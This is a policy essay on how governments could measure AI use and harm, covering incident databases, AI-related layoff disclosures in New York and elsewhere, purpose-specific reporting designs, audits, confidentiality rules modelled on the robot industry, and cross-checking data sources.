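Even a complete register would be a poor measure of deployment. A developer registers a hiring tool once, whether one company uses it or 5,000 do, and public bodies are the only users that have to register. Many consequential uses also fall outside the eight areas. If the Seoul insurer moved to Europe, its claims tool for broken phones wouldn't be on the list, because the Act's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

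### Why incident counts need a measure of use

Very few organisations have to report when AI causes harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules as of May 2026. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. No other jurisdiction had a mandatory reporting scheme for AI.

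Researchers fill the gap with public databases of incidents in the news. The totals in such databases depend on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose a database records 100 AI incidents one year and 300 the next, and the share of incidents it captures stays the same. Incidents per use fell by 25% if use grew fourfold, but rose by 50% if use only doubled. The database can't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous, because it doesn't measure use.

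Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate use and harm separately, then sort each risk by the two trends. A risk is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't shrinking, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use isn't. They tried the method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The number of reports was a very poor guide to the rise in harm. One database had two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the later reports covered many conversations each, so the estimated total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

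These problems are a reason to collect better incident data. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a system for reporting harm after release, because even good safety policies won't prevent all harm. They also point out that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers over AI.

### What employers admit about jobs

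Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that give notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. According to National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none cited AI. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that still no notice had cited AI by 3 December 2026.

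Employers are less reluctant to mention AI elsewhere. By the end of November, US employers had cited it for 142,393 job cuts in 2026, or 21% of the total, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Possibly none of these cuts led to a notice in New York, but it is more likely that employers give different reasons to different audiences. A company may want investors to hear that AI lets it manage with fewer people, but it gains nothing by telling the labour department. Neither figure reliably measures how many jobs AI replaced.

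The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Other states are nonetheless adopting similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which applies from July 2027, requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff and requires the state to publish a quarterly summary. SB 951 leaves the penalties for breaking the layoff law unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

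New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill in June 2026 (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. They would also have to describe how people oversee the AI (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). As of early September, the governor had not signed the bill (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

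The question about unfilled vacancies is an improvement, since AI can reduce employment without layoffs. The enforcement looks weak, though. According to *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (林, 2026), fines could reach $500 a day, but a company would have 90 days to correct a violation after the state notified it. A company could apparently file nothing, wait for the notice and then comply without paying a fine.

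Two versions of a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, are before Congress. According to Giella, the bill would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Unless the bill sets out how to decide whether AI caused a layoff, it will have the same problem as New York's checkbox.

### What each purpose requires

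The schemes above mostly rely on one kind of record for every purpose. The table lists a suggested minimum for each of four purposes.

| | Labour policy | Safety | Security | Agreements between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit to count | Hours or tasks that workers do with AI | Decisions delegated to AI, and incidents | Suspicious accounts and attacks | AI chips and large data centres |
| Detail | Occupation, industry and region | Each high-stakes application | Single users, but only with grounds for suspicion | Each site |
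| Frequency | Quarterly | Quarterly, and within days for serious incidents | Within hours | Continuous, with inspections at short notice |
| Who reports | Workers and firms | The firm that uses the AI, and the developer for faults in a model | Developers, cloud companies and victims | Governments and data centre operators |
| Who may see it | The statistical office, with totals for everyone | The regulator, with totals for everyone | A few investigators | Inspectors whom both sides accept |
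| Least intrusive data | Survey answers linked to payroll records | Three counts per application, and incident reports | Alerts, with conversations only under a warrant | Chip counts and power use |

A statistical office could ask employers which tasks their staff do with AI, link the answers to the payroll records governments already hold, and compare hiring at heavy users of AI with hiring at similar firms that use little. This would be more reliable than asking managers why they cut jobs, since it wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to blame AI, and managers often don't know the reason, particularly when a job was never created. The comparison still wouldn't prove that AI caused a difference in hiring, because firms that adopt AI differ in other ways too.

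The office would also need results by occupation. If a translation agency loses an insurer's contracts because the insurer now translates with AI, a comparison of firms would show the agency as a shrinking company without AI, which would make AI look good for jobs. Figures for translators as an occupation would show the loss. Quarterly data would be frequent enough, since a retraining programme takes months to set up.

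Safety monitoring has to rely on reports from the firm that uses the AI, because only that firm knows who made the final decision. It could report three numbers for each high-stakes application without revealing anything about a particular customer: how many decisions the AI made or recommended, how many of these a person changed, and how many a customer successfully challenged.

Suppose the insurer reports that its staff changed 60 of the software's 10,000 recommendations in a month. That could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is paying attention. An auditor could re-examine 300 of the approved recommendations. If 15 were wrong, that would imply about 500 mistakes in all the approved recommendations, so the staff caught only about one mistake in nine. The regulator would learn far more from this than from a statement that a person makes every decision.

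The regulator also has to decide who must report. Thresholds based on training compute are unsuitable because they don't measure use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that suits the policy's aim, and mention the number of users as one alternative. For delegated decisions, the number of people affected would be better still, since the insurer's claims tool has no users but affects thousands of customers.

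Security agencies need quick reports about a few people, so statistics are mostly irrelevant to them. An AI developer can search its own records for suspicious patterns and alert the agencies, and investigators can then get a warrant if they need the conversations. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has records of the attack. The first record may then come from the victim, so requiring victims to report attacks could reveal more than adding another requirement for developers. The public doesn't need to see these records, but it should know the number of alerts and warrants so it can judge whether the agencies use their powers sparingly.

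Agreements between states are hardest to monitor when they cover how AI is used. An inspector can't prove that a defence ministry isn't using an AI agent for a forbidden purpose, because the ministry could run a copy of the agent on machines the inspector has never seen. Limits on training are easier to check, but still difficult. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Those chips would make up about 0.15% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 and draw around 32 megawatts.

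A small AI site could escape notice among ordinary data centres, so satellite monitoring wouldn't be enough. Inspectors would have to follow chips from the factory and check that each one is where its owner says it is. They wouldn't need to see the models or the data. A promise not to use AI in certain military decisions would still depend largely on trust, whistleblowers, and records of who authorised what.

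### Comparing ways to collect the data

Five designs could supply most of these data.

| Design | What it would be best at | What it would miss | How people might game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better official surveys | Who uses AI, what for, and why others don't | AI that respondents haven't noticed | Little reason to, unless money or penalties depend on the answers |
| Usage data passed to a statistical office | Volume by country and industry | Open-weight models and who made the decision | Users could pad their requests |
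| Registers of high-risk uses | Which consequential uses exist and who is responsible | Uses outside the official categories | Describing AI as a minor part of the decision |
| Confidential reports from the largest providers | Computing, in-house use and faults in models | Small providers and open-weight models | Choosing definitions that flatter the company |
| Sampled audits | Whether the other reports are true | Rare misuse | Tidying up before an announced visit |

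Surveys are the obvious place to start because the systems for running them already exist. The most useful addition would be a question about work done without a person, such as "In the past month, did software make or recommend decisions about customers, staff or applicants? If so, roughly how many decisions were there, and how many did a person change?" Some firms would have to guess, but even a guess to the nearest power of ten would distinguish a firm that delegates 100 decisions a month from one that delegates 100,000.

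Registers could be much more informative if they also recorded the number of decisions each system makes per month and the share that people change. They also need permanent identifiers for each system. Some US agencies don't keep them, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name. With that method, a renamed system can look like one retirement and one new deployment.

Usage data and confidential reports could come from the same companies but should go to different bodies. A statistical office needs regular figures in a fixed format and has no reason to act against anyone. A safety regulator needs to ask follow-up questions, such as why a developer's internal use has tripled, and may have to intervene. If one office did both jobs, a company that feared enforcement would have less reason to be frank about its usage.

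Audits are expensive, but a small number can be enough to detect false reporting. If 5% of firms file false reports, auditing 60 firms at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Estimating how common false reports are takes a larger sample, because finding three in 60 audits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

Audits deter false reports only if the penalty makes up for the small chance of getting caught. If a false report saves a firm $20,000 and the chance of an audit is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $1 million, which is $20,000 divided by 0.02. Governments are unlikely to fine a mid-sized employer that much for a false report, so audits should concentrate on the firms with the most to gain from one. Embedded assessors, like METR's staff at Anthropic, can examine one company in much more depth, but governments couldn't place them at thousands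 of firms.

### Could AI companies copy the robot industry's scheme?

AI companies could copy much of the IFR's method. Every quarter, each provider could fill in two questionnaires like those for robot suppliers. One would divide its usage in each country by kind of work, and the other by the customer's industry. Both would separate chat products, API requests and agents, and list the provider's in-house use. Usage that another company resells would go in a separate column, so that the accounting program's supplier could report it under insurance instead of software.

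The IFR's confidentiality rule would work less well for AI. The rule hides any figure based on fewer than four companies, and only a few companies provide most of the world's AI. It could therefore hide many figures in a detailed table, such as AI use by law firms in one Korean province.

| Number of providers | Share of categories with fewer than four providers |
|---|---|
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 17% |
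| 20 | 0.1% |

A few years ago, 20 robot makers belonged to the IFR. With that many suppliers, the rule would hide almost none of the table, but with six it would hide two-thirds. Broad categories would reduce the loss. If each of the six suppliers had customers in 90% of the categories, the rule would hide less than 2% of them.

A category with four providers may not be safe to publish either, because the rule does not depend on their size. If four providers have 80, 10, 6 and 4 units of usage, the published total is 100. The company with 10 can subtract its own figure to find that its three rivals have 90 between them. If it knows that two of them are small, it has a good estimate of the largest. Statistical offices have stricter rules for such cases, but these would withhold even more data.

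AI companies also have less reason than robot makers to report honestly to their own industry association. Robot suppliers mainly want to know how their market is growing. An AI company's usage figures could affect its share price, a merger review or a new safety law, so it would want a say in what the association counted. Competitors would also have to trust a shared association with some of their most valuable secrets.

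A public statistical office would be a better choice. It could require companies to report, keep the raw figures confidential by law and inspect how each company produced them. It could also use unpublished figures in its own calculations, such as an estimate of how AI affects output in small industries. Ministries would get the results without seeing any company's figures.

No single country's office could do this easily, because much of the AI that Koreans use comes from American companies. Korea could make reporting a condition of selling AI to Korean customers, but if 50 countries did the same, each with its own definitions, providers would face a lot of work and the results wouldn't be comparable. It would be simpler for an international body to run one questionnaire and give each country its own results. Chinese providers might refuse to take part, which would leave the figures least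 complete for some of the countries other governments most want to know about.

### The case against more monitoring

The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk AI, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. An insurer with six such systems would pay €143,100 to €242,400. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's amendments mostly delayed the problem instead of fixing it.

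These costs cover far more than reporting, including risk management and human oversight. A firm can answer a few survey questions in minutes. Governments could also reduce the burden by surveying only a sample of firms. New York's bill would require a report from every business with more than 50 employees, but a random sample of 2,000 would be enough to estimate the share that had left vacancies unfilled because of AI to within about two percentage points. A state needs a complete list only when it wants to inspect or contact particular firms.

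Critics also fear that monitoring AI will become a way to monitor people. The best protection is not to collect conversations. Labour ministries don't need them, and safety regulators need them only to investigate a particular complaint or incident. The objection is strongest for security agencies, which sometimes do need conversations, and courts should have to approve each request.

Reporting rules can also favour large companies. A cost of €40,400 per system is trivial for Microsoft, but the same money might pay a start-up's programmer for several months. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the meetings where officials decide what counts as a token or a high-risk use. The EU's amendments simplify some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

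Exempting small firms from reporting loses less information than one might expect. In the United States, a threshold of 50 employees would exempt 95% of firms and still cover almost three-quarters of employees. But a size threshold works badly for safety, because a company with ten employees can use software to decide millions of cases. Stopping large companies from shaping the definitions is harder, but a statistical office that publishes its methods and consults users of the data as well as suppliers has a better chance than an industry association.

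The last common objection is that official numbers will look more exact than they are. Newspapers reported the US inventory's 3,611 entries to the last digit, although nobody agrees on what an entry is. Publishing ranges would help, but offices should also be willing to publish nothing. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat that as a finding. But governments will make decisions about AI even without good data, and if there are no official figures, they will use estimates from companies that sell AI, which are no less uncertain.

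### Checking one source against another

A false report is hardest to detect when nobody else has a record of the same event. Value-added tax reduces this problem for sales between businesses, because a seller that hides a sale risks exposure when the buyer claims the tax back. Much AI use also creates two records of the same event.

Suppose the insurer tells a regulator that its software recommended decisions on 1,000 claims last month. Its AI provider billed it for 150,000 requests, which at 15 documents per claim implies 10,000 claims. The insurer would have to explain the difference. A provider that exaggerated its usage would face a similar check, because its cloud company knows how many chips the provider rented. That check would catch only large exaggerations, since more efficient models can do more work on the same chips.

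Using several sources helps only if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. If each of three independent checks has a 60% chance of exposing a false report, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If all three rely on the same log, which the company may have altered, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 40%. A survey answer, a provider's bill and a chip count are fairly independent, unlike three statistics that a provider calculates from one database.

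It also helps if the sources have opposite reasons to mislead. Employers have reason to play down AI in layoff notices and to play it up for investors. A labour department could list the companies that publicly blamed AI for job cuts, look up the notices they filed in New York, and ask them to explain the discrepancy. This would take a few weeks and require no new law. For government agencies, Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest comparing official inventories with signs of AI in agencies' published documents, which could reveal use at agencies that don't have to report.

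Some uses of AI leave little record outside the firm. If an insurer runs an open-weight model on its own server, the purchase of the server may be the only external evidence. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a clerk read the file before refusing a claim. If the law let customers ask who made the decision, an auditor could compare the insurer's replies to a few hundred of them with the totals it had reported to the regulator.
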